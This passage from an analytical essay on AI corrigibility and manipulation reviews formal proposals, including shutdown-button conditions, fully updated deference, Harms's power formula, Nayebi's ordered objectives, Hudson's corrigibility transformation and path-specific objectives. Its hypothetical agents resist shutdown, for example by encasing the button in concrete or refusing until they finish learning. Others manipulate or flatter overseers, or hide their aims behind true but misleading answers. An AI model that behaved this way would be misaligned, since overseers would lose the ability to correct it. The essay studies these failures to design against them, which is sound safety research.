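| Privileged reward | One self that the designers pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as the null policy | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

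Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF for chatbots is closer to final reward, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Training on a frozen reward model resembles initial reward.

Under initial reward, the learning is uninfluenceable, but the AI still changes Derek because the present Derek wants to become a poet. Initial reward can also trap people. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the designers collected his feedback, the AI would keep him a conspiracy theorist by pulling him back whenever he began to doubt.

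Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all the influence that Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider undesirable in these three cases by following the null policy every time. For the reader, the null policy is to show ordinary news. Both would also leave Diana on her couch, and constrained real-time reward would rule out much of what tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to do.

ParetoUD can still permit questionable influence. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This influence passes ParetoUD, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues mark it as hard to assess. Every possible Charlie may prefer the result, but a rule about whether people approve of outcomes doesn't cover how the AI brings them about, which in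 this case is by frightening him.

Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. They prove that, in simple cases with two selves and a one-way change, an AI maximising real-time reward will find it worth changing the person once it plans far enough ahead, if the new self is easier to please on average over the long run. With Bob, this happens when the AI plans three turns ahead. An AI that plans only one turn ahead doesn't change Bob, but it serves the clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after that turn.

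These examples prove that each rule can fail. They don't show how often each would fail, or that a better ninth rule is impossible. Some of the verdicts are debatable, as the paper acknowledges. For example, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him less happy, and plenty of people would think a friend who encouraged him had helped him.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up the model and accepts that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changing preferences count. It proposes that designers also try to align the way people's evaluations change. This addresses the right problem, but designers would still have to decide which changes are good.

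### A definition or an assumption

These results show that designers must supply some value judgement that they can't get from behaviour alone, but not that it must be a definition of manipulation or consent. For Ruth, it may be enough to assume that smokers who say they want to quit usually mean it. For Bob and Diana, it is enough to decide to count Bob's earlier self and Diana's later self.

A supporter of the definition-first view could reply that this works for two people but not for a general assistant, which will meet millions of cases that nobody has judged. The assistant would need a general rule for telling Bobs from Dianas, and that rule would look a lot like a definition of legitimate influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also expect systems used in open-ended settings to need some general rule.

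That is a good reply, but the rule could be a learned concept. Bob and Diana are indistinguishable only to a system whose only input is numbers. A language model can distinguish a story about conspiracy theories from one about exercise. The theorems do imply that the value judgement comes from the labels the model learns from, so designers have to decide whose labels to trust. Ward's theorem is a reason to prefer judges who never interact with the agent.

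If reward learning needs assumptions rather than a finished definition, researchers don't have to wait for philosophers. They can start with a few assumptions and measure how much their results depend on them. An assistant could work out what it should do for Ruth under several plausible accounts of her weaknesses, act where they agree, and ask her or a human reviewer where they don't. For example, telling her the clinic's opening hours is probably fine under every account, but booking the scan without asking her isn't.

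Pairs of stories like Bob's and Diana's, with identical numbers, would also be useful for testing what changes people's judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions can directly evaluate changes in the person. The model currently can't explicitly represent Ruth's wish that someone would make her care more about her health.

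## Formal designs for corrigibility, and what they leave undefined

If overseers can always correct an AI, its designers may not need a complete account of manipulation before they switch it on. Suppose the designers of Ruth's health assistant forget to treat flattery as manipulation. An overseer reads the logs, sees that the assistant has been flattering Ruth, and retrains it. The designers only had to ensure beforehand that the assistant would let overseers correct it.

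But people decide whether to correct an assistant based on what they believe about it, and the assistant can affect those beliefs. If it persuades the reviewers that its compliments do Ruth good, they won't correct it. Overseers therefore need an agent that doesn't manipulate *them*, at least about whether to correct it. Researchers have proposed several ways to build one. If any of them works without a definition of manipulation, that is strong evidence against the definition-first view.

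### The shutdown button

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "corrigible" to AI research in a 2015 paper about an agent with a task and a shutdown button. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their conditions, which come to this:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
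3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its task as usual.

Conditions 2 and 3 forbid some manipulation, because an agent that talks a worried operator out of pressing the button has stopped them from pressing it. But the conditions don't distinguish this from honest advice. If the agent truthfully warns that shutting it down now would cut the power to a hospital, the operator may also decide not to press the button, and most people would want to hear that warning.

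It is hard to write a score that makes an agent meet all five conditions. Max Harms gives the example of an agent that earns up to 100 points for shutting down once someone has pressed the shutdown button, and otherwise earns points for making paperclips. If paperclips are easy to make, it can earn trillions of points by first encasing the button in concrete. If they are hard to make, it presses the button itself.

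Designers can adjust the score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. It then has no reason to influence that decision. But people can interfere with paperclip production in other ways, so, as Harms points out, an agent that makes paperclips would still gain by making them trusting and docile.

### The billionaire's valet

Armstrong (2018) argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that strong corrigibility requires designers to work out human values first. In his example, a valet works for an ageing billionaire who is writing his will. The billionaire wants to look through the family photo albums while he decides how to split his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see every picture, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting the best photographs of him on top. That would plainly be manipulation, and a representative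 selection would be better.

In a harder version of the example, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to choose as he would have in his prime, but he has a badly distorted picture of himself at that time. The valet has to decide which version of him to keep in control. If the billionaire would rather give to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, whatever the valet teaches him will partly determine what he values.

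Armstrong thinks an AI could probably learn to avoid obvious abuses, such as tricks, threats and slanted information. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, it could reach the same result without them. He concludes that designers must judge corrigibility by its outcome, comparing the person's resulting beliefs and values with some ideal version of them. To make that comparison, the AI has to do almost all the work of finding out what people's values are, even if it aims only for a range of acceptable outcomes. Once it has done that, it might as well pursue those values directly.

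The argument assumes that designers can judge only methods or outcomes. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose ideas had prompted it, said they can also ask what the AI is trying to do. He wouldn't want his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, even if he enjoyed the conversation, so he would ask it what it was trying to achieve. If it said it was trying to get him to value X, he would tell it to stop. To hide that aim, it would have to lie and keep its answers to his further questions consistent with the lie. Christiano thinks a series of such tests would distinguish an AI that behaves corrigibly from one that is building up a set of lies, with no unclear cases in between.

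Armstrong called this a better version of corrigibility than he had seen, but replied that it is trivial to mislead people with true answers. For example, a scheming valet could truthfully say that he was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

Rohin Shah also appealed to motives. Suppose the AI urges the billionaire to look at charities' administrative costs. It is incorrigible if it does this because such charities are easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it does this because the billionaire is frugal. Ideally, though, it would list the approaches that might convince him and ask which one he would endorse. Shah conceded that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good test for a bad one, but he thought the problem looked tractable.

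These replies have the person decide, when asked, which aims are unwelcome, instead of relying on a general definition of manipulation. That saves a lot of work whenever the AI has an aim and will report it.

Wei Dai, another commenter, described an AI with no hidden aim. It tells the user that there are good philosophical reasons to value X and offers to go through the arguments for and against. It is completely honest, but it overrates certain kinds of argument and explains them so clearly that they become very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, get honest answers and still end up with a mistaken value.

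Dai also asked whose control counts. If the AI answers to the user as they were before the conversation, nothing brings the AI back towards the user's old values once it has changed them. If it answers to the user as they are now, it can change the standard they would use to correct it. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted an AI that changes people's values only in ways they want, so that they do no worse than they would by reflecting without it. He wasn't hoping for an AI that removes the possibility of moral error. He guessed that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries have caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will.

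Dai answered that small errors could compound. Many people have little idea how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine how those values change. He and Christiano eventually agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve this problem, but disagreed about how urgent it is.

Armstrong's argument therefore holds for unintended influence, where there is no aim to forbid and only the outcome could reveal that something went wrong. It is much less convincing for deliberate manipulation. Armstrong sees a use for moderate corrigibility as a temporary safeguard for AI advisers that help people work out what they value. He writes in *The limits of corrigibility* that his own techniques would, at best, turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk with no goal behind it.

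### Would a nearly corrigible agent finish the job?

Christiano gives another reason for thinking designers can start with an imperfect agent. An agent that has learned its overseer's preferences wrongly will normally pass the errors on to any successor it builds. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's real preferences, and it knows the overseer wants it to approximate them better. An agent that starts close enough to corrigibility should therefore become fully corrigible. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his name for this, a "broad basin of attraction". On this view, an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of manipulation would point out doubtful cases and welcome correction.

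*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this process would stop too early. It compares AI developers to engineers who must build a cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The engineers will soon find and fix the leaks, but to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Developers have no such theory for the change from a closely watched model to one that has run large research projects and helped to redesign itself. They can train against any bad behaviour they see but can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

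Suppose an agent has 100 flaws, of which 80 show up in tests, and each round of testing removes half of the visible ones. After seven rounds, fewer than one visible flaw remains on average, so the agent looks almost perfect to the testers even though it still has the 20 flaws that the tests don't reveal.

According to the post, removing 80 flaws is better than removing none, but failure is still close to certain. That seems too confident, since the estimate comes from imagining how a hypothetical mind could pass every test and then go wrong, a method that by the post's own account could exaggerate the risk. The argument about hidden flaws doesn't depend on the estimate, though, and it persuaded Harms, who had relied on the basin in his own proposal. Harms now adds that a slightly more corrigible mind may not be a slightly altered version of the present one. Developers might have to build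 an almost entirely new system to get it, and could lose what they had.

In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms and Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at the same research institute, both treat superintelligent AI as an imminent extinction threat. Harms still thinks that aiming for corrigibility is the most plausible way to build it and survive, but Gillen doubts that this would work on an early enough try.

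Mistakes about manipulation are especially likely to stay hidden, because they can leave the manipulated person with no wish to complain. The person who watched the climbing video, for example, was glad to have seen it. If the people who talk to an agent also correct it, a small error in its idea of manipulation may make them less able to see the error, and the agent then leaves the basin. Reviewers who read only the logs could still notice the flattery that charmed Ruth.

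### When an agent has learned enough

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI propose that an AI should pursue whatever people want while remaining unsure what that is. This uncertainty is meant to make the AI defer to people. If they try to switch it off, it learns that it was probably about to do something they didn't want, so it has a reason to let them.

Suppose Ruth's assistant can book her scan at once, or propose it and let her refuse. A scan she wants is worth 10 and one she doesn't want is worth −10 (these numbers are invented too). If the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants it, booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Because she will turn down a scan she doesn't want, proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the assistant proposes it.

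Once the assistant is 99% sure that Ruth wants the scan, booking at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. If Ruth also refuses by mistake 2% of the time when she does want it, the value of asking drops to about 9.7, and the assistant books without asking. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains why it matters for shutdown. An agent that expects to learn what it needs can do better by its own standards if it refuses to be switched off now, finishes learning, and then acts on its conclusions.

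If the assistant has learned correctly, this may do no harm. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that what it learns depends on assumptions it can't check against behaviour. If it assumes that Ruth refuses out of fear and not because of what she wants, it will interpret every refusal as more fear.

Russell objected that the agent in MIRI's example becomes certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better answer. He argued that if they left in a goal 99.9% as good as the real one, people would probably still do far better than they would without the agent. Yudkowsky replied that the agent can stop asking without being certain, because it stops once it no longer expects to find evidence that would justify asking. He thinks any learning rule that people now know how to write would still be far from their real values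 at that point.

So they disagree about whether the agent could get stuck with a badly wrong model of people. A careful reasoner has some protection, because if people panic when it was almost sure they would be pleased, it should suspect it has missed something. But this helps only if it treats the panic as evidence of what they want. If it attributes the panic to confusion, it doesn't need their answer and has a good reason to try to change their minds. Uncertainty can make an agent deferential for a while, but designers who want to correct it later need deference that lasts no matter how much it learns.

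### Harms: power without changed values

Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, because any other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. His formula starts from power. He defines people as having power over something if their actions make it turn out the way they want.

In his example, Queen Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If someone with random tastes ordered for her, her meals would be worth 13.3 to her. The difference, about 31, is her power over her diet. With perfect servants it rises to nearly 57. But if the servants ignore her orders and work out her favourite from her body language, she eats pizza every night and her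 power is zero.

An agent that cared only about power might increase it by reshaping Alice's values. To prevent this, Harms multiplies the agent's contribution to her power by a measure of similarity, which compares the values she is likely to have with those she would have had under the null policy:

corrigibility = gain in power × similarity

Similarity is 1 if nothing changes and approaches 0 as the two sets of values diverge. Harms admits that multiplying power by similarity discourages honest information as well as manipulation. Suppose Ruth's assistant can increase her power by 10 if it handles her appointments, or by 12 if it also tells her the facts about her cancer risk. The facts change what she cares about and reduce similarity to 0.7. Telling her then scores 12 × 0.7, or 8.4, which is less than 10, so the assistant withholds the facts. Harms's companion formula for manipulation,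 which reduces to 1/similarity − 1 when nobody loses power, gives the honest conversation a manipulation score of 0.43.

The formula also makes it harder for the assistant to protect Ruth from other people. If a tobacco company would have changed her values if the assistant did nothing, the assistant does best when her values change in the same way. It might even change them itself. Harms suggests comparing its behaviour with a world where it freezes for only a minute or so. That would let it help her resist the company if she asked, but the comparison wouldn't distinguish true information from manipulation.

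He later found a worse fault. The formula for Alice's power subtracts how good Alice would find a world in which someone with different tastes gives orders that suit those tastes. The agent can raise the result by making that world as bad as possible. For instance, it could obey orders that don't match the speaker's tastes and ruin everything when the orders do match. Real people mostly give orders that match their tastes, so the agent would usually ruin everything for them. Harms now wants to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale.

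Harms had warned readers from the start that the formula was wrong, and had put more trust in training a model on carefully selected examples of corrigible behaviour, which would make manipulation a learned concept. The failure of one formula doesn't refute the wider proposal, but it is useful evidence about the definition-first view. Harms tried to define manipulation exactly, and an agent that maximised the resulting formula would have been worse than one with no definition.

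### Nayebi: five objectives in order

Nayebi's design does without a definition of manipulation. It uses a version of the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act at once, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the assistant off. The assistant has five objectives, from most to least important:

1. Wait for the person's decision.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
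3. Make only true statements.
4. Avoid side effects that close off other options.
5. Do the task.

The assistant adds up its scores on these objectives, with weights far enough apart that it never gains by giving up safety for the task. Suppose honesty has a weight of 4, side effects 3 and the task 1. The honesty score is +1 if every statement is true and −1 otherwise, the side-effect score runs from −1 to 0, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. A lie then lowers the total by 8 points and can gain back at most 3 on side effects and 2 on the task.

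Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for such an assistant is always to wait, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. If the assistant has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans badly, the upper bound on its chance of failure rises in proportion to the error. These results guarantee more than Harms's formula does, and they don't depend on the assistant staying uncertain about what people want.

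The theorem for several rounds is much more restrictive than it first appears, because it covers only assistants that give little weight to the future. Its discount factor, *γ*, is the weight the assistant gives to the next round relative to the present one. Every safety margin has to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times a total that includes the weights of all four safety objectives. One of those margins is smaller than the side-effect weight, and the total is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if *γ* is below 1/9. Such an assistant gives a result three rounds away less than 0.2% of the weight of a present one, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that plans a long campaign of persuasion.

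In this design, a statement is true if it fits the state of the world and what the assistant has observed. Nayebi accepts that true statements can mislead, and relies on the side-effect objective to block those that lead towards irreversible outcomes, so a misleading truth with a reversible result can get through. The assistant also still earns task points when the person says yes, which gives it a reason to choose the true statement most likely to get a yes. The mailbox assistant did much the same when it offered to "tidy up". If the mail program keeps deleted messages for a month, the side-effect objective may barely penalise that offer.

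By another theorem, people benefit from the assistant on average if the overseer is vigilant, meaning that she switches it off whenever its proposal is worse than stopping, given what she has seen and what the assistant has told her. Someone who always drew the right conclusion from what she heard would be very hard to manipulate. The assistant would also wait for an ordinary overseer's answer, but that answer might be wrong.

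Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever break the corrigibility conditions. Auditors can still check a limited number of steps. This result is a reason to keep checking, but it isn't specific to manipulation, because the same limit applies to almost any behaviour a program might eventually show.

### Hudson: no reward for avoiding correction

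Nayebi makes obedience outweigh the task. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the agent's reason to avoid correction in the first place. The method works on any goal that doesn't value avoiding updates for its own sake:

1. Let the agent reject updates for free. Each choice now has two parts, what to do and whether to accept updates.
2. For each action, predict how much reward the agent would eventually earn under its original goal if it rejected updates.
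3. Give the agent that predicted amount immediately, whether or not it really rejects them.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates, and make the agent care only about this immediate reward.

Suppose a job is worth 10 to the agent if nobody changes its goal. If the agent accepts updates, someone will probably change its goal, and the job is worth only 4. The agent could also disable the update system before starting, which reduces its reward by 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are as follows.

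| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the job and accept updates | 4 | 10.1 |
| Disable the system, do the job and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the system, do the job and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

If the agent had no way to reject updates, it would disable the system, because 9 is more than 4. Under the transformed goal, it does the job and plans as if no update will get through, but still accepts updates.

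The same calculation applies to persuasion. Suppose the agent could spend an hour writing a reassuring report to dissuade its developers from an update. It would lose that hour and gain nothing, because its reward is already calculated as if no update will succeed. The agent therefore has no reason to manipulate its developers about updates, and the design achieves this without defining manipulation. The incentive to accept updates doesn't depend on accurate reward predictions, since the same prediction applies whether the agent accepts or rejects them.

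Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't strictly discourage interference that requires no sacrifice from the agent, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting updates does require one. That is harder with words than with hardware. If the agent has to write a report anyway, adding a soothing phrase may require no sacrifice. The agent has no reason to include the phrase, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

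None of this protects Ruth, because the transformation is supposed to preserve whatever the original goal would have the agent do. An assistant that earns a point per booking will keep flattering her until its developers notice and update it, and it has no incentive to help them notice. Other researchers have proposed that a corrigible agent should keep people informed, so that they ask for a shutdown whenever one would be beneficial. Hudson leaves this to the original goal, whose designers would have to distinguish informing the overseers from manipulating them.

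Designers must also decide which updates come through "proper channels". This requirement partly substitutes for consent, because an update counts as valid if it arrives in the right way. A signed command is far easier to specify than consent, but if an outsider deceives the person who holds the key, the resulting update still counts as proper.

Hudson tested the method in two small grids. In the first, the agent had to pass tiles that might shut it down. Some tiles were proper commands and others were not, and the agent could disable either kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the improper ones, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit and could trigger an update by picking unripe fruit under supervision. Agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, though giving agents a large reward for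 being updated also worked well. These results support the claim about incentives but don't test whether it holds for an agent that can talk, because the grids contain no conversation. Hudson names language models as a next step and warns that an agent could do permanent damage before anyone updates it.

### What the designs take as given

| Design | What designers must supply | Is manipulation among the terms? |
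|---|---|---|
| Harms | Whose power counts, a range of values people might have, the null policy, and a measure of similarity between values | Yes, defined as lost power or changed values, which also covers true information |
| Nayebi | Rules for when a statement is true, other goals for measuring side effects, a prediction of what happens if the assistant does nothing and, for the theorem about benefit, a vigilant overseer | No. Truth and reversibility take its place |
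| Hudson | The original goal, proper channels for updates, a free way to reject them, and a way to predict reward | No, unless the original goal has to mention it |

Nayebi and Hudson show that part of the definition-first argument is wrong, because designers can give an agent reasons to accept correction without defining manipulation, at least in a formal model. But their guarantees mostly concern what happens after someone decides to correct the agent. Overseers can't correct a poor grasp of manipulation until they notice it, and none of the guarantees covers an agent that leaves them contented and mistaken. Only the assumption that the overseer is vigilant rules out that case.

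A supporter of corrigibility could reasonably answer that independent reviewers, not the agent, are responsible for finding faults. If so, the plan needs both corrigibility and oversight, and the quality of the reviewers matters at least as much as the formula.

### Where to start

According to Wiblin, Harms thinks that effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility and that the field needs empirical work. Harms would begin with a narrow set of tasks, list as fully as possible what manipulation would look like in them, and train a model on examples that hardly anyone would dispute. He would train it to be passive outside those tasks, then gradually widen what it may do. Ruth's assistant, for example, might answer questions about scans and book them on request, but not start conversations about her feelings. This approach uses a partial definition of manipulation, which he expects people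 to improve while the model is in use.

A critic of his proposal worried that such examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that the model would learn one of them by chance. Researchers could test this by training models on examples from different groups of people and comparing how the models handle new cases.

Hudson's method seems the best candidate for a larger trial because its central claim is easy to test. Researchers could give a language model a goal, tell it that an update is coming, and see whether it tries to argue its developers out of the update, with and without the transformation. They would need to let the model make some of the arguments without giving anything up, because the theorem is weakest there. They could also try Christiano's question on models they had secretly trained to push a particular view, and count how often repeated questioning reveals that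 aim.

The most direct test of this position would be to train an otherwise corrigible assistant to treat flattery as harmless, then ask two groups of reviewers to find and repair the fault. One group would work with the assistant for a month, and the other would only read its logs. If the first group missed the flattery and the second found it, developers could rely on later correction only from people the assistant had not flattered.

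## Formal designs that remove the incentive or limit the effect

Overseers can correct flattery only if they notice it. Designers could instead build a health assistant that gains nothing by changing Ruth, so it has no incentive to flatter her. Or they could build one that avoids large effects on anything, including her, so its flattery can't do much harm. With either design, the argument goes, nobody has to work out which changes in Ruth would be bad.

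### Compensating the agent

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe ways to make an agent indifferent to whether some event happens. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot correctly judges from looks whether someone is an adult two times in three. It can also check a visitor's ID, but loses 1 point for doing so. Afterwards a human checks 1% of visitors and corrects any wrong decision about a wristband, and the robot loses 1 point for each correction. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

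The robot gives wristbands to everybody because that earns it 0.99 points per visitor, while giving them only to people who look like adults would earn it about 0.50.

One remedy is a corrective reward. Suppose the robot's goal changes from *R*, assigning wristbands correctly, to *R*′, selling drinks, when it moves to the bar. At that moment it also receives

*C* = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*R*′),

where *V*\*(*R*) is the most it could still have earned under the old goal and *V*(*R*′) is what it expects to earn under the new one. A visitor with a wristband is worth 1 point at the bar and nothing more under the old goal, so *C* is −1 and cancels the sale in advance. The robot no longer profits from extra wristbands, so it goes by people's looks. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent behaves optimally for *R* before the change and for *R*′ after it.

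Another remedy gives the robot a fixed reward whenever no human checks the visitor. Only checked visitors can then affect its decisions, so it acts as if a human will check everyone. Giving a teenager a wristband now brings a fine and no sale. Going by looks is worth 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a point per checked visitor, while giving everyone a wristband is worth nothing.

Designers can use these methods without fully understanding the original reward, and the agent stays indifferent even if it becomes much more capable than they are. Suppose Ruth can turn off her assistant's reminders, and the assistant expects 0.6 points from her with reminders on and 0.1 with them off (invented numbers). If it receives a corrective reward of 0.5 when she turns them off, it expects 0.6 either way. It then gains nothing by making her feel guilty, and its designers didn't have to decide whether doing so counts as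 manipulation. But it also gains nothing by telling her, truthfully, that the clinic uses the reminders to announce cancelled appointments.

The compensation has to match what the agent expects. If the assistant expects 0.8 points with reminders on and its designers assumed 0.6, it still gains 0.2 by talking Ruth out of turning them off. Designers also have to choose which event to make the agent indifferent to. If the assistant got the same reward whether or not Ruth booked, it would have no reason to flatter her, but it would also have no reason to help her book. Indifference suits events that are separate from the agent's job, such as whether someone switches it off.

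### Giving no credit for changed opinions

Booking is the assistant's job, so designers need a way to reward bookings without rewarding every way of getting them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose ignoring any gain that comes through a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs might qualify, because a company may be unable to say which beliefs its users ought to have, and trying to do so may be unethical.

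In a causal diagram of an app that recommends videos, the choice of video affects the number of clicks along two routes:

- choice → how much of its budget the app has left → clicks
- choice → the user's tastes → clicks

The route through the user's tastes gives the agent a reason to control them. Designers can't remove that route from the world, because videos do change tastes, but they can remove it from the agent's calculation. Let *U*(*a*, *Z*) be the total reward when the agent takes action *a* and the delicate facts are *Z*. An ordinary agent maximises

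*U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*a*</sub>),

where *Z*<sub>*a*</sub> is what the delicate facts will become after *a*. A path-specific agent maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>),

where *ā* is a default action that the designers have picked. *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub> is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can't raise its score by changing anyone's tastes.

In an invented example, a user called Omar opens the app on Monday and Tuesday, and the app earns 1 point per click. On Monday he has a 60% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 50% chance of clicking on an angry political one. If he sees the political video, his chance of clicking on another one on Tuesday rises to 90%. If he sees the cooking video, his tastes stay the same. The default action is to show a cooking video.

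| Monday's video | Clicks on Monday | Clicks on Tuesday, with his real tastes | Ordinary total | Clicks on Tuesday, with his default tastes | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Politics | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The ordinary agent gives up a tenth of a click on Monday to make Omar easier to please on Tuesday. The path-specific agent gets no credit for changing him, so it shows him cooking, without anyone having to decide whether an interest in angry politics is bad for him.

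The agent still responds to tastes that change for other reasons. If an election makes Omar keen on politics, the agent will show him politics. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which would be worth 10, and the long way round is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent goes the long way. But when they made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. That is reasonable for a robot that can't undo the push, but more worrying for an assistant that talks to someone every day, because the assistant could benefit from each change it accidentally causes in that person without aiming to cause any.

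### Choosing what is delicate, and the default

If the designers of Ruth's assistant mark her opinions as delicate, it gets no credit for bookings that come from flattery or from telling her about her cancer risk. It does get credit for making the form shorter, which is useful, but also for ticking the "book now" box in advance. If she doesn't notice the tick, it can produce a booking without changing any of her opinions. To rule this out, the designers would have to mark her attention as delicate too, and they would think of doing so only if they already suspected that pre-ticked boxes were manipulative. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

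In Omar's case, any fixed default removes the agent's reason to change his tastes. If the default is an old recommender that always showed politics, his default tastes on Tuesday give 0.9 clicks whichever video he sees on Monday. Cooking then scores 1.5 and politics 1.4, so the agent still shows cooking.

The choice of default matters more when the agent has to prepare. Suppose the app must decide on Monday which videos to buy for Tuesday. With the old recommender as the default, it plans for an Omar who clicks on politics 90% of the time, so it buys only politics videos. The real Omar spends Monday watching cooking videos, and on Tuesday the app has only politics to show him.

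Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the default tastes: a simulation of how people would change under a trusted policy, a rule for how tastes usually drift, or the tastes people had at the start. They consider the simulation the most principled, but it is also the most demanding. Beyond a single step, designers can't measure these path-specific effects by experiment alone, and have to simulate people or make further assumptions. A simulator that accurately predicts how people's opinions respond to messages would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

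Several designs in earlier sections are special cases of this one. In counterfactual reward learning, for example, the delicate part is the reward function itself. This is probably the easiest case, because designers can isolate a reward function from the rest of the world much better than they can isolate a person's opinions.

### An agent can do harm without having a reason to

Suppose Omar already likes politics slightly more than cooking, and would click on it 65% of the time on Monday. By default, his tastes on Tuesday would give 0.65 clicks. Politics then scores 0.65 + 0.65, or 1.30, and cooking scores 0.60 + 0.65, or 1.25. The path-specific agent shows him politics because that is what he wants today. By Tuesday his click rate has risen to 90%, the same as if the agent had set out to change him.

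Removing the incentive to manipulate people is therefore enough only if untargeted influence does them little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others push them in many directions. Stability seems less likely for someone who gets most of their advice from a single assistant.

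Their main experiment shows what happens without stability. They trained a population of small neural networks to recommend 10 types of article to 10 types of user. They assumed that users became more interested in whatever they saw, and that those who got good recommendations came back more often. Path-specific training shifted users' preferences less than ordinary training on clicks did, with little loss of accuracy, and all three kinds of default worked about equally well. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were completely random. A more accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster whether or not it has an incentive to.

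The simulation assumes that exposure creates interest, so it isn't evidence of how stable real people are, but it does show that their stability has to be investigated. Farquhar and colleagues say that one counterexample can prove a system unstable, but that proving stability is an open problem. They add that the earlier methods they generalise also depend on stability, which nobody had previously acknowledged.

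This weakens the case for doing without definitions. To say whether Omar's drift is harmless, someone has to judge which changes in him would be bad, and the design was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The judgement is easier than the original one because it concerns a measured effect on many users rather than every message an assistant might send.

### Penalising large effects

If drift is the problem, designers could penalise change directly, whatever the agent's reasons. Alex Turner and colleagues proposed one such method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It gives the agent a list of other goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. Its score for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

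*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*₀).

Here *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could go on to get under goal *i* after taking *a*. The default action *a*₀ is usually to do nothing. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. The penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them, so the agent has less reason to collect power.

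The goals on the list don't have to resemble what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in a range of small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing their task. This is probably because breaking something or getting stuck interferes with nearly any goal. The result is good evidence that designers can reduce side effects without listing them, but it may not extend to manipulation, because moving around a grid is very different from talking to someone.

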